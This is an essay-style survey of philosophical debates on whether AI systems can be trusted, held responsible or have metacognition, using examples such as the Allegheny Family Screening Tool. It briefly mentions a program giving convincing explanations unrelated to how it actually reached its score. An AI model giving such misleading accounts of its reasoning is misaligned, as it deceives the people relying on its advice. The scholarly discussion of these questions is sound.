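# Moral competence in artificial agents: whether machines can have the metacognition that trust and moral responsibility require

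## Trust, moral responsibility and metacognition

Moral competence is the capacity to recognise moral considerations and to act on them because they are moral. Most adults have this capacity, and philosophers of artificial intelligence ask whether a machine could have it too. The question matters in practice because computer systems already advise judges, doctors and social workers on decisions that can harm people. Some of these systems also estimate how likely their advice is to be right. In humans, the ability to make such estimates is part of metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. Philosophers disagree about whether it would be appropriate to trust or blame a machine with a similar ability.

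Suppose a child-protection office uses a program to rate telephone reports of possible neglect. The program rates one report "high risk" and gives a 90 per cent chance that this rating is right. A caseworker has to decide whether to send an investigator to the family. Does the 90 per cent mean that the program knows anything about its own workings? May the caseworker trust the program, or only use it? If the rating is wrong and the family suffers, who has to answer for that? "Know", "trust" and "answer for" each have several meanings. In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, Behdadi and Munthe (2020) reviewed the debate on whether machines can be moral agents and could not always tell whether the two sides were arguing about the same thing.

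### Reliance and trust

To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will perform, even if one isn't certain that it will. Richard Holton, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, requires only that a person make plans around the supposition that the thing will happen. People rely on alarm clocks in this way, which is sensible if the clock is reliable. A reliable clock consistently rings on time, and would also do so in other relevant circumstances that could have arisen. A clock that has rung on time for a year but would stop in a power cut is less reliable than one would think from its record alone.

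Trust involves more than reliance. The moral philosopher Annette Baier distinguished the two by how people may properly react to failure. Someone whose alarm clock does not ring can be disappointed, but if a friend promised to wake her and could not be bothered, the friend has let her down and perhaps betrayed her. Most philosophers therefore describe trust as reliance plus what Katherine Hawley calls "some extra factor", though they disagree about what that factor is. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, Durán and Pozzi (2025) apply the same contrast to cars, which drivers may call trustworthy although nobody thinks that a car owes them an apology for not starting.

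Baier's test has exceptions. Parents sometimes lend the car to a teenager they half expect to misuse it, hoping the gesture will make him more responsible. If he does misuse it, they have less reason to feel betrayed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats such "therapeutic trust" as unusual. Ordinarily, trust leaves the other party some discretion, and past a certain point, the more one checks and constrains people, the less one trusts them. A caseworker who works out every rating again from the case file before acting on it hardly trusts the program, even if she says she does.

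Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing trusted, and either can exist without the other. Durán and Pozzi give the example of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over twenty years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her. Similarly, a survey showing that caseworkers trust their software would not establish whether the software is trustworthy.

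Philosophers commonly analyse trustworthiness as reliability plus a further element, and most candidates for that element concern motives. Russell Hardin thinks a trustworthy person counts the other's interests among her own because she has an interest in continuing the relationship, which he calls encapsulated interest. The encyclopedia gives the counterexample of an employer who treats the women on his staff reasonably well because he wants to keep them around to fantasise about. He reliably looks after most of their interests, but they would not call him trustworthy if they knew why.

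Baier holds that a trustworthy person acts out of goodwill, meaning care for the one who trusts her or for what that person has entrusted to her. This explains why indifference can feel like betrayal. But relying on someone's goodwill seems neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. People trust strangers without supposing that the strangers wish them well, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Zac Cogley therefore argues that trust involves believing that the other person owes one goodwill, which the trickster does not believe. Other philosophers explain trustworthiness by moral integrity or obligation, so that one can trust a stranger to be decent by presuming that she is committed to common decency. Critics object that such theories moralise trust by requiring a moral motive where ordinary trust may not require one.

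Whether a machine can be trusted depends almost entirely on what one thinks trust requires beyond reliance. Few people would credit a scoring program with goodwill, or with a stake in its relationship with a caseworker. Durán and Pozzi also survey other accounts. Some philosophers say that trusting an AI system is simply relying on it without monitoring it, and others say that trust that seems to be placed in the system is really placed in its designers and developers. A dependable program could easily merit unmonitored reliance, but defining trust this way gives up the contrast between relying on a clock and trusting a friend, which was the original reason for separating trust from reliance.

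### Moral agency and responsibility

A moral agent is a being whose conduct others can judge by moral standards and whom they can hold responsible for it. Behdadi and Munthe find two conceptions of moral agency in the literature on machines. On the standard view, a moral agent must be rational, have free will or autonomy, and be phenomenally conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that agent. On the functionalist view, an entity need only behave and react in certain ways, which defenders of the standard view would regard as mere signs of the real capacities. Some functionalists separate moral agency from responsibility, accepting machines as moral agents but declining to blame them.

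Causing harm is not enough to make someone morally responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes causal from moral responsibility with the examples of a young child who causes harm and an adult who flips a switch with no reason to expect the explosion that follows. According to the same encyclopedia's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts of moral responsibility share three conditions: the person had a causal part in the outcome, could know and consider the likely consequences, and acted freely. Software can make the knowledge condition harder to meet even when a human makes the final decision. A 2016 investigation of risk scores in American courts showed that the judges who used them in sentencing did not fully understand how the scores were calculated, partly because the algorithm was proprietary.

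Someone who meets these conditions may be responsible in more than one sense. Suppose a caseworker leaves reports from a poor district unread because she thinks the families there are not worth the trouble. Her conduct expresses her values, and her colleagues may think her callous for it. Philosophers call this kind of responsibility attributability. She is also answerable, because her colleagues may ask her to justify what she did. She is accountable if she is a fitting target of praise, blame or sanction, as she would be if her colleagues could fittingly resent what she did, reprimand her or dismiss her.

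David Shoemaker argued in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) that the three terms in the title name distinct conceptions of responsibility. One of his examples is a mother who still cares for her son, a serial killer, although she judges him worthless. Her love reflects on who she is, but Shoemaker thinks there is no point in asking her to justify it, because it isn't based on a judgement about reasons. Smith (2012) rejects the division in a reply with the same title. She holds that being morally responsible for something always means being open, in principle, to a demand to justify it.

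Their disagreement is clearest in Shoemaker's example of a married couple, George and Martha. In one version, George gives Martha her least favorite flowers every anniversary, and she is quietly disappointed. In the other, he has several affairs, and she swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thinks that Martha holds George answerable for the flowers and accountable for the affairs. Smith replies that the failures differ in seriousness, but George bears the same kind of responsibility for both. She adds a variant in which Martha loses her temper over the flowers. George has done nothing new, so Martha's anger can hardly have changed the kind of responsibility he bears.

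If Shoemaker is right, a machine might be responsible in one sense but not in another. If Smith is right, its responsibility depends on whether it makes sense to demand a justification from it, which she distinguishes from asking for an explanation. A man can explain why he is short, but it makes no sense to ask him to justify it. A printout of the factors that raised a family's rating explains the rating, but it would be the program's justification only if the program had itself judged what those factors are reasons for.

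Many philosophers think that blame is also unfair without moral competence. Susan Wolf's example is JoJo, the son of an evil dictator, who grows up to imprison and torture his subjects as his father did. JoJo is happy with who he is, but Wolf argues that it may still be unfair to hold him responsible, because his upbringing left him unable to appreciate that his actions are wrong. Gary Watson adds that blame is a kind of message, and is pointless when the recipient cannot understand it. Others, including T. M. Scanlon, think a person can be blameworthy for cruelty even if he could not have recognised that it was wrong.

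A program might produce morally acceptable output without competence of this sort. Its ratings might be ones no ethicist would fault because its designers had removed every objectionable input, even if nothing in the program recognized a moral consideration as one. Anderson and Anderson, whose argument Behdadi and Munthe discuss, think that to do right, a machine need only act as morality requires and be able to cite an acceptable principle. They do not claim that this would make it responsible. Purves and colleagues object that even a robot whose moral decisions always matched human ones would not make them for the right reasons. More examples of good decisions would not settle this disagreement, because both sides can accept the same examples.

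### Metacognition

The processes behind an agent's output may be more informative than the output itself, which is why metacognition is relevant. In *Metamemory*, the psychologists Nelson and Narens (1990) divide cognitive processes into two levels. The object-level carries out tasks such as storing or retrieving a fact, and the meta-level contains a model of what the object-level is doing. In monitoring, information flows up from the object-level to the meta-level. In control, it flows back down to start, continue or stop an object-level process. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening to a telephone handset and control to speaking into it.

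They give the example of a student preparing for an examination. She tries to recall a date, senses that she does not know it well enough, and goes back to the page. She moves on when her sense of mastery reaches the level she set herself. Monitoring can guide behaviour in this way even when it is very inaccurate. In an earlier experiment by Nelson and Leonesio, participants were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it, but they then recalled 49 per cent of the items.

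Nelson and Narens compare this arrangement with others that lack one of its parts. In one, a mechanism has information about a system but no power over it, like a spy or a time traveller who may not alter history. In another, two heads of department exchange information about their departments, but neither is above the other. The model replaces the vague question of whether the screening program "knows itself" with two narrower ones. The first is whether the 90 per cent comes from something that tracks how the program processed this case. The second is whether the figure changes what the program does next or only appears on the screen.

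Nelson and Narens are also careful about what people's reports about their own minds can prove. They treat these reports as data that a theory of the underlying process has to explain, much as a student of optics examines a telescope to find out where it distorts. Early astronomers, by contrast, assumed that the telescope showed them what was there.

Some metacognition requires no concept of a mind. In *Metacognition*, Proust (2025) describes an experiment in which twenty-month-old children turned to a caregiver for help selectively, when they could not remember where a toy was. Children of that age do not yet talk about mental states. On Proust's account, they rely on procedural metacognition, in which a feeling of uncertainty guides them, and such feelings are reliable because of their past association with success or failure. Metarepresentation is the ability to represent a mental state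 as a mental state. An adult who thinks "I believe I locked the door, but I may be remembering yesterday" is representing a belief as something that could be false. The ability to attribute mental states emerges at around age five.

Peter Carruthers and others, whom Proust calls monists, deny that the toddlers' behaviour is metacognition. They count uncertainty as metacognitive only when a creature judges that it is uncertain, and they explain what infants and animals do by simple learning about rewards. Their opponents, the dualists, point to brain recordings from animals sorting odours, in which the firing of cells tracked confidence in the decision rather than recent rewards. If the monists are right, a machine that cannot represent a belief as a belief has no metacognition, however reliable its confidence figures are.

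How well a person monitors herself is different from how well she performs. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well her confidence distinguishes her right answers from her wrong ones. Metacognitive bias is a general tendency to report high or low confidence, regardless of how good the answers are. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, warn that the correlations many researchers use to measure the link between confidence and accuracy can also reflect response bias.

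Suppose three students each get seven out of ten questions right. Ana is sure of exactly those seven. Ben is sure of all ten, so his confidence is biased upward and has no sensitivity, meaning that it doesn't distinguish his right answers from his wrong ones. Carla is unsure of every answer but always slightly less unsure of the right ones, so her confidence is biased downward but as sensitive as Ana's. A caseworker deciding when to follow a program's ratings needs sensitivity most, because the program's confidence can't help her choose if it is 90 per cent for right and wrong ratings alike. Human confidence is also an uncertain guide to accuracy. Proust reports experiments suggesting that it often tracks how consistently a person would give the same answer, and a consistent answer can still be false.

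Philosophers use these concepts to defend three positions on machines. Some argue that a machine need not be a moral agent if it is reliable and reports how reliable it is. Others think that a machine able to regulate its own conduct could be accountable in a modest sense. A third group thinks that moral competence requires feeling or understanding, and that self-regulation provides neither. The three groups disagree about whether a reliability report is a metacognitive state, what experiments show about self-monitoring in language models (the systems behind chatbots), and whether reported reliability can replace trust. They also disagree about which kind of metacognition moral responsibility requires and who is responsible when a self-reporting system fails.

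## The view that reliable machines need not be moral agents

In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published guidelines for "trustworthy AI". The group accepted that people do not usually describe machines as trustworthy, but it applied the word to AI technology itself as well as to the people and organisations behind it. Some philosophers think this was a mistake. They think a machine that advises people should be reliable, and that making it a moral agent would not further benefit those who depend on it.

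### Reliance without trust

Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) argues against trusting AI, but not against trusting the people who make it. Ryan compares three accounts of trust. On the rational account, trusting someone means predicting from the evidence that she will do what one relies on her to do, whatever her motives. The affective account adds Baier's requirement that she act out of goodwill. On the normative account, she must act because she ought to, and others may blame her if she fails.

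A self-driving car can meet the requirements of confidence, competence and vulnerability, which all three accounts include. A passenger may be confident that the car will bring her home, may have good evidence that it is competent, and is vulnerable because it could crash. But Ryan argues that nothing matters to the car, so it cannot be moved by the thought that someone is counting on it, and that it is not an appropriate subject of blame. He confines the argument to narrow AI (systems for specific or limited tasks). Such systems satisfy only the rational account.

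Ryan then denies that the rational account describes trust at all. He borrows the philosopher Onora O'Neill's point that competent people with the same evidence should agree on how reliable someone is, but need not agree on whether to trust him. For example, enemies sometimes sign a peace treaty even though each has broken its word before. Since trust can go beyond a person's record or fall short of it, Ryan concludes that a prediction based on the record is a form of reliance rather than trust.

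Ryan also discusses a story in which Tavani imagines owning a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur. Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital, but the robot refuses to drive through a red light. Tavani feels let down, but he admits that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, because its programming left it no alternative. Ryan thinks disappointment is the right response to a machine that fails, whereas the people behind the machine can be trusted. Users of eBay, for example, rely on its website to work, but they can trust the company to deal with fraud. Ryan fears that companies would find it easier to shift responsibility onto their algorithms if they could call those algorithms trustworthy.

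Much of this depends on how trust is defined. Someone who finds the rational account of trust adequate can accept everything Ryan believes about cars and robots and still call them trustworthy. His argument also doesn't establish whether a machine with moral motives would be any safer to use.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

In *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) agree with Ryan that present machines cannot be morally trustworthy, since this would require moral rationality, their term for doing the right thing for the right reasons. They add that we would not need morally trustworthy machines even if we could build them.

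Their main example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a program that helps child-welfare services decide which reports of mistreatment to investigate. When someone phones in an allegation, the tool combines hundreds of pieces of data into a score out of 20, which predicts how likely child-welfare services are to be involved in the case in the long term. If the score reaches a certain threshold, an investigation is mandatory. Otherwise, an employee called a screener decides whether to open one, using the score as one more piece of information.

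The screener can consider things missing from the tool's data, such as whether a caller has a motive for lying or misunderstands a family's culture. Parents in a custody battle sometimes report each other repeatedly, and the tool tends to rate a case as more severe as allegations accumulate. A screener who recognises these "retaliation reports" can discount the score. According to Dorsch and Deroy, studies have consistently found that screeners do not rely on the tool too much. They need a way to tell which scores to follow.

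### The argument that moral trustworthiness is unnecessary

Dorsch and Deroy's argument runs as follows:

1. The screener, the children and their carers are vulnerable because a score may be wrong and may still influence the decision.
2. This vulnerability would disappear if the screener always followed the score when it was right and departed from it when it was wrong.
3. A change to the tool therefore reduces the vulnerability only if it helps the screener to tell right scores from wrong ones.
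4. Making the tool morally rational would not help her to do that.
5. So the tool does not need to be morally trustworthy.

"Morally trustworthy" could mean several things, so Dorsch and Deroy consider four capacities that designers might try to simulate. One is moral agency, which Floridi and Sanders (2004) define as being a source of actions with moral consequences. The tool already meets this definition because its scores affect families. But that power is what makes families vulnerable, so it can hardly be what protects them.

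Designers might instead have the tool simulate moral responsibility, so that people would be justified in praising or blaming it. Dorsch and Deroy think praise and blame are meant to shape someone's conscience. A supervisor who reprimands a screener for ignoring a report may change how the screener feels about the next report. The tool has no emotional or social self for a reprimand to affect, so blaming it would be a conceptual mistake.

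Dorsch and Deroy define moral accountability as the capacity to correct one's behaviour so that it complies with moral norms. This is narrower than being a fitting target of blame or sanction. Suppose the tool learned to stop raising its scores in response to retaliation reports. It would have corrected a mistake that is unfair to families, so some people would call it accountable. Dorsch and Deroy point out that statistical models already use their errors to update their predictions. The improved tool would be more reliable, but Dorsch and Deroy cannot see how it would be more trustworthy in any other way.

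Dorsch and Deroy therefore propose the Principle of the Non-equivalence of Trustworthiness and Reliability, which holds that scientific and policy communication should use "trustworthy" only when it means something more than "reliable." The test is whether a sentence loses any meaning when "reliable" replaces "trustworthy." "The tool is more trustworthy now that it discounts retaliation reports" loses nothing, so "reliable" is the right word. Some critics think it trivial to point out that AI cannot be trustworthy, but Dorsch and Deroy answer that calling it trustworthy spreads misinformation and could lead people to mistrust science.

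The remaining capacity is moral rationality, and a machine that had it would be trustworthy in a sense that goes beyond reliability. Following the philosopher Allan Gibbard, Dorsch and Deroy think that an agent can respond to a moral norm either by understanding it as a norm or by having emotions that motivate it to comply. They argue that neither would help the screener.

Defenders of this view test the value of understanding by imagining that a human who is a perfect moral agent replaces the tool. The screener still cannot tell whether a given score is accurate, even though it now comes from someone who would never knowingly do wrong. Being good does not teach anyone which facts about a household predict neglect, and an amoral statistician might know much more about that.

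A tool that understood norms could at least show the screener which norm lay behind its score, such as Dorsch and Deroy's example, "Good parents ought not to have criminal records". She might find this useful, if only because it would show her that the reasoning was crude. But designers could give her the same information with a program that understood no norms, by having it highlight or summarize the factors that raised the score.

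Emotions would be even less useful. If the tool reported that fear, rather than sadness, had led it to score a case at 15 out of 20, the screener would have to work out what was frightening about the case. Giving her the explanation directly would be simpler.

The argument omits one way in which a good colleague helps. Because she cares about the child, she will mention that she could not reach the school, or that she has never seen a case like this one. Dorsch and Deroy could treat this in the same way as explanations, since a program can report uncertainty without caring about anyone. They propose that the tool give a second number for the reliability of its score, so that a screener could distinguish an 18 with 80 per cent confidence from an 18 with 20 per cent. They call machines that can do this quasi-metacognitive. However, a program lacks the caring colleague's own reason to be candid,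 and whether it reports its uncertainty depends on the people who built and tested it.

The claim that calibrated reliance would make the vulnerability disappear seems weaker to me than the claim about moral rationality.

An investigation is mandatory once a score reaches the threshold, so the screener cannot decide how much to rely on the score, and a wrong one affects the family whatever she thinks of it. Better information would help her only with cases left to her judgement.

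It is also unclear what makes a score right. Dorsch and Deroy first describe the score as a prediction that child-welfare services will be involved in a case, and later as the likelihood that intervention is needed. The two can differ. If an office investigates poor families more readily than rich ones, the tool may correctly predict that the office will be involved with a poor family that needs no intervention, and a screener who followed every accurate prediction would follow this one. So a tool can be reliable at its task, and the screener's reliance on it perfectly calibrated, while families are still treated unfairly. This does not mean the tool should be a moral agent, since the people who choose what it predicts could notice the problem themselves.

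### What trust is for

Dorsch and Deroy think trust can be useful between people. They give the example of asking your partner to cut your hair. Your partner has never cut anyone's hair, so it makes little sense to call them reliable at it. You may still let them try, because you know that they care how you would feel about a careless job and will do their best. Trust lets you go ahead when you know less about someone's ability than you ought to. This often works because good people tend to take care, and care sometimes makes up for lack of practice.

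This gap need not arise with a tool like the one in Allegheny. Its developers can compare its predictions with what happened in past cases and tell the screener how often it was right, so she does not need to rely on its character. Dorsch and Deroy therefore limit their argument to machine-learning systems trained on data with a "ground truth", a known right answer that developers can check the system's output against.

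This limit excludes many cases. A chatbot that advises someone on whether to forgive her brother has no answer key. Even where there is one, it covers only the kinds of case in the data, and a screener who receives an unfamiliar kind of report is in much the same position as the person in the barber's chair. Dorsch and Deroy consider the suggestion that a morally trustworthy machine could justifiably be used in novel situations. They reply that using a machine without the required training would violate ethical codes and be bad engineering. That is sensible advice for a child-protection office, but the argument offers little guidance to the people who constantly give general-purpose chatbots tasks that nobody has tested them on.

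### Trustworthiness as meeting one's obligations

Other philosophers think that machines can be trustworthy without being moral agents. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, begin with the lists that companies and governments publish of features trustworthy AI should have, such as safety, fairness and explainability. These lists do not explain why some features belong on them and others do not. The usual philosophical accounts of trustworthiness explain this by appealing to goodwill or good character, which Simion and Kelp consider too centred on human beings. They think that some self-driving cars are more trustworthy than others, and that this would remain true if it turned out that no car has a will or a character.

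They also consider Katherine Hawley's view that to be trustworthy is to avoid unfulfilled commitments. This requires no particular motive, and one might say that a machine's design commits it to certain tasks. But a cancer-diagnosis system could have a design that leaves it unable to recognise the most ordinary tumours. It would do everything its design commits it to, yet it would plainly be less trustworthy than a system that can recognise them. Hawley's view also implies that one can be trustworthy by making no commitments at all, so a self-driving car that never undertook to drive anyone would count as trustworthy.

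Simion and Kelp propose that trustworthiness is a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. On their view, an AI system is maximally trustworthy for a task if and only if it has a maximally strong disposition to meet its obligations to perform that task. The closer it comes to this maximum, the more trustworthy it is. Whether it is correct to call the system simply "trustworthy" depends on the conversation, which determines which tasks are relevant and how strong the disposition must be. A patient and a hospital manager might have different tasks in mind when they discuss the same system.

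The obligations come from functions. A heart has the function of pumping blood, so there is a way it should work, and we can say that a heart beating at the wrong rate is malfunctioning without supposing that the heart has motives. Artefacts have design functions, which come from their designers' intentions. They can also acquire etiological functions, which come from a history of success. For example, knives still exist partly because they have cut well in the past and this benefited people.

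When a system's design function conflicts with its etiological function, the etiological function takes priority. Simion and Kelp apply this to the defective cancer system. It works exactly as its designer intended, but diagnostic systems continue to exist because they recognise tumours, so it fails to meet an obligation it has as a diagnostic system.

The account also explains why the published lists vary. A credit-scoring system plausibly has an obligation to be explainable, because people refused a mortgage need to know how to improve their score. Patients may not need an explanation of how a diagnostic system works, since most would not understand it.

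### Objections to the obligation account

In 2023 the *Asian Journal of Philosophy* published a symposium on this proposal. Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, thinks it uncharitable to object that only a creature with a mind can have obligations. Simion and Kelp need machines to have obligations only in the sense that a heart should pump blood. Anyone who rejects this would have to deny either that machines have functions or that functions give rise to norms.

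Choi is more skeptical in *The Trustworthiness of AI*. He imagines a human being whom a bioengineer creates with a mind set on navigating vehicles, and who survives because she navigates well. She meets the conditions for having navigation as a function, yet she has no obligation to navigate. Choi asks why a satellite navigation system should be any different.

Kelp and Simion (2024) reply in *Trustworthy AI* that functions do not create an unconditional obligation. A navigation device that nobody installs in a car has not failed in any duty, because it ought to guide people to their destinations only when it is working normally in normal conditions. This makes the obligation more precise, but it does not explain why Choi's navigator has no such obligation when she is at the wheel. Perhaps the "ought" that applies to devices is weaker than the one that applies to people. If so, Choi's example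 does not refute the account, but meeting one's obligations means something different for a machine than for a friend.

Choi also argues that a device can be more trustworthy for doing more than it is obliged to do. Kelp and Simion reply with the example of two nurseries that have identical records, except that one gives the children a sticker at the end of the week. Parents may prefer that nursery, but they have no reason to think it more trustworthy. Healthier meals might give them a reason, but a nursery arguably has an obligation to feed children well.

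Machines with bad functions pose a more serious difficulty. Carter points to YouTube's recommender system, which developers optimised to keep people watching and which researchers have blamed for promoting conspiracy theories. If every function creates relevant obligations, the system is maximally trustworthy as long as it keeps people watching. Simion and Kelp could avoid this by counting only representational functions, such as correctly identifying a tumour or a face. But then AlphaCode, a system that writes useful computer programs, would not qualify as trustworthy, only because its function is practical.

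Kelp and Simion accept the first of these results. They say the recommender is trustworthy for keeping people watching but not for preventing conspiracy theories, because that is not one of its functions. They compare it to a gang member who promptly carries out a killing when his boss orders one, and who is trustworthy in his role even though the role is abhorrent.

Rune Nyrup would instead derive a machine's obligations from the norms that should govern the social practices in which it takes part. Kelp and Simion object that this would bring machines under moral norms too easily. Factory machines have taken over work from people, but it seems implausible that moral norms therefore apply to them. Kelp and Simion prefer to say that moral norms govern what people do with a machine. On this view, if a recommender promotes conspiracy theories, that is a reason to modify it or not to use it,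 but it doesn't affect how trustworthy the recommender is.

In the same symposium, Fei Song's *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023) defends the goodwill account and argues that current machines can only be reliable. She thinks we can trust the network around a machine, provided that the technology is reliable and the people involved are trustworthy. According to Kelp and Simion, she objects that their account has the unwelcome implication that machines can betray us.

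They are not sure this is unwelcome. They recall Hawley's example of a colleague who brings extra sandwiches to work every day. One may rely on him to bring them tomorrow, but he has no duty to, and one is not entitled to feel betrayed if he forgets. If betrayal requires only that someone was entitled to expect better, in the sense that a norm applied, then a diagnostic system that misses an obvious tumour might count as betraying someone. They add that people ordinarily say they trust a new, well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's old one, and that anyone who rules out trust in machines has to explain why all these people are mistaken. A network such as an institution may also treat a group unjustly even if everyone in it has goodwill and all its machines are reliable, and Song's account would still tell us to trust it.

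The point about ordinary speech counts against Ryan, who regards trust in AI as misplaced. It counts less against Dorsch and Deroy, whose rule covers scientific and policy communication, not how drivers talk about their cars. The sandwich example explains why people may legitimately expect a machine to work, but it does not show that the machine's failure wrongs them, which is what most people mean by betrayal.

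### Whether the disagreement is about a word

Dorsch and Deroy's rule can be applied to Simion and Kelp's account. Suppose someone says that one diagnostic system is more trustworthy than another because it recognises ordinary tumours. Replacing "trustworthy" with "reliable at what diagnostic systems are for" barely changes the meaning. The words after "reliable" are needed because a system could be perfectly reliable at the wrong thing, such as crashing whenever it is shown a tumour. Dorsch and Deroy have no reason to object to this qualification, since they also assess the Allegheny tool by how well it does a particular task. On either view, a hospital deciding whether to buy the system could run the same tests and would not need to look for goodwill.

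The disagreement about the machines themselves is therefore largely verbal, but the disagreement about people's attitudes is more substantial. Simion and Kelp want an account on which it can be rational to trust a diagnostic system, because they fear that patients who do not trust it will refuse to rely on it, even when it is better than a doctor. Dorsch and Deroy fear that calling it trustworthy will encourage people to make moral judgements about it that cannot be correct. Which danger is greater depends partly on how people respond to the word "trustworthy", which philosophical analysis cannot settle.

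The gang-member example gives some support to Dorsch and Deroy. A minister who asks for trustworthy AI presumably wants some assurance that it will treat people decently. On Simion and Kelp's account, a trustworthy machine has to be fair only insofar as fairness is part of its proper functioning. If counties kept a screening tool because it saved time, and its unfairness to some families didn't affect their decision, the tool could be both trustworthy and unfair. The word "reliable" is less likely to mislead the minister, since nobody expects a machine to be fair just because it is reliable.

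### Epistemic trustworthiness

In a footnote to their 2024 paper, Dorsch and Deroy mention that one might trust AI in a purely epistemic way, that is, only as a source of knowledge or a tool for acquiring it. They set this possibility aside because they regard trust in general as a moral notion. Dorsch took it up with Moll in *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024). Dorsch and Moll argue that people will perceive a decision-support system as epistemically trustworthy if it follows sound epistemic practices in explaining its decisions. They still regard such systems as tools. They call them quasi-partners because the systems lack the social responsibility of genuine partners, and they describe the idea of partnership as an advantageous fiction.

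Dorsch and Deroy had already suggested what such explanations might look like. The Allegheny tool might show a score of 18 with a reliability of 90 out of 100, and cite a parent's recent charges for substance abuse. It might also show that without those charges the reliability of the same score would fall to 20. The screener could then check whether the charges were real and whether they mattered.

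"Why We Need Epistemically, Not Morally, Trustworthy AI", by Dorsch, Moll and Deroy, is listed as forthcoming in *Philosophy & Technology* on *John's Research*, Dorsch's online list of publications. The title keeps the earlier rejection of moral trustworthiness but introduces epistemic trustworthiness, and the subtitle also calls for collective accountability. The new phrase need not break the rule about language, because "reliable" does not cover a system's ability to give reasons its users can check. A thermometer, for example, can be reliable without explaining anything.

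However, Dorsch and Moll's argument is about what people will perceive as trustworthy, and perceptions can be wrong. Zholia Alemi's patients presumably thought her explanations were those of a qualified psychiatrist. A program could likewise give a plausible reason that had little to do with how it arrived at its score, and a screener convinced by it might follow the score when she should not have. To be epistemically trustworthy, the system would have to give explanations that are accurate as well as convincing.

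## The view that self-regulation could make a machine accountable

Dorsch and Deroy thought a screening tool that learned to correct its own unfair scores would only become more reliable. Some philosophers, however, think the capacity for self-correction could eventually make a machine accountable for what it does. They point out that we judge one another by what we can observe, and argue that a machine could pass the same tests. They do not claim that the machine would feel guilt or anything else.

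### Moral agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders's *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) defends an early version of this view, a "mind-less morality". According to Behdadi and Munthe, it requires a moral agent to interact with its environment, to be able to change itself without an immediate external cause, and to be able to adjust how it changes itself in light of what happens. An email filter that learns from its mistakes arguably meets all three conditions, and it can do some harm if it hides a job offer.

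Floridi and Sanders reach these conditions by choosing a "level of abstraction", which is roughly how much detail one considers when looking at human beings, our model of moral agents. In close detail, beliefs and feelings seem essential, but with less detail only the three conditions remain. They add that nobody has direct access to other people's minds. Since we ascribe moral agency from what we observe, they think moral agency is a matter of observable features.

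This doesn't follow, just as it doesn't follow that measles is a rash because doctors diagnose it by one. Johansson, whom Behdadi and Munthe also discuss, concludes more cautiously that moral agency may well require beliefs, desires and even consciousness, but that we should treat anything that shows the usual signs of them as if it had them.

Floridi and Sanders suggest that people censure or modify a machine that does evil instead of blaming it. Behdadi and Munthe think we should stop asking what moral agency is and ask how far machines ought to take part in practices that normally assume it, such as holding one another responsible. The answer would depend on how valuable a machine's work is, what harm it might do, and how its inclusion would affect everyone else. We might extend responsibility to machines gradually, as we do with children.

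This approach faces what Behdadi and Munthe call the demarcation problem. Any criterion that excludes machines may also exclude some people who should be included, and broadening it to include all of them may admit machines that should be excluded. For example, requiring remorse might exclude people with unusual emotional lives, whereas requiring only obedience to rules might include a lift that does not move when overloaded.

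### What blame and praise respond to

Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, thinks our existing practices favour some machines. She begins with P. F. Strawson's idea that a responsible agent is a fitting target of responses such as resentment and gratitude, and asks what those responses can detect.

Suppose a man promises to help a friend move house but stays in a bar to watch the end of a match, and the friend finds out and resents him. Breaking the promise would have been wrong even if the friend had never found out. But the resentment gives the man another reason to keep his promises, because being resented is unpleasant. If he keeps them from now on, others cannot easily tell whether he does so because breaking them is wrong or because he wants to avoid resentment. We also seldom ask people why they did the right thing, and we may praise someone for being helpful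 when he only wanted to impress onlookers.

Gogoshin concludes that blame and praise directly influence only behaviour, and that they track the capacity to comply reliably with moral norms. On her view, a robot with that capacity would be morally responsible. It would lack what she calls moral autonomy, the ability to act for moral reasons, but she suspects that many people who count as responsible lack it too.

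She concedes that robots could not be hurt by blame or be forgiven. Blaming them might leave a "blame vacuum" and make them scapegoats for the people who built them. She first replies, following Angela Smith, that being responsible is different from being an appropriate target of open blame. She adds that victims often get no satisfaction from human wrongdoers either, such as those struggling with addiction or mental disorder. She proposes "alternative accountability structures", institutions that would make amends on behalf of those who cannot, and thinks they could also cover robots.

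Gogoshin is right that motives are hard to see, but she may underestimate how much we care about them. If someone treads on my foot and I learn that he was pushed, I stop resenting him, although his behaviour and the injury are the same. She accepts that we look into motives after a wrong, but thinks that this mostly affects punishment. It is also unclear how a capacity to comply differs from a good record of complying. We blame people when they do not comply, so a responsible agent who fails must differ somehow from a machine that breaks down.

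### Brophy's criteria for language models

Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, also judges machines by their behaviour, but leaves responsibility aside. He is concerned with large language models, which do not follow explicit rules that an inspector could read. He proposes ten criteria for deciding whether to use such a system where its decisions matter morally:

- *Moral concordance*: its responses fall within the range that people could ethically defend.
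- *Context sensitivity*: it adjusts to the morally relevant details of a situation.
- *Normative integrity*: it keeps to a defined set of values and resists biases in its data.
- *Metaethical awareness*: it acknowledges reasonable moral disagreement.
- *Systemic resilience*: it continues to behave well when someone tries to subvert it.
- *Trustworthiness*: its performance on the other criteria justifies people in relying on it.
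- *Corrigibility*: people can correct it effectively.
- *Partial transparency*: it gives some useful insight into how it reached a decision.
- *Functional autonomy*: it can work without constant supervision.
- *Moral imagination*: it can respond to new problems and criticise bad norms.

The last of these is the most demanding. Brophy imagines a system trained on texts from the time of American slavery, which might condemn Huckleberry Finn for helping Jim escape. Ideally, the system would approve of what Huck did.

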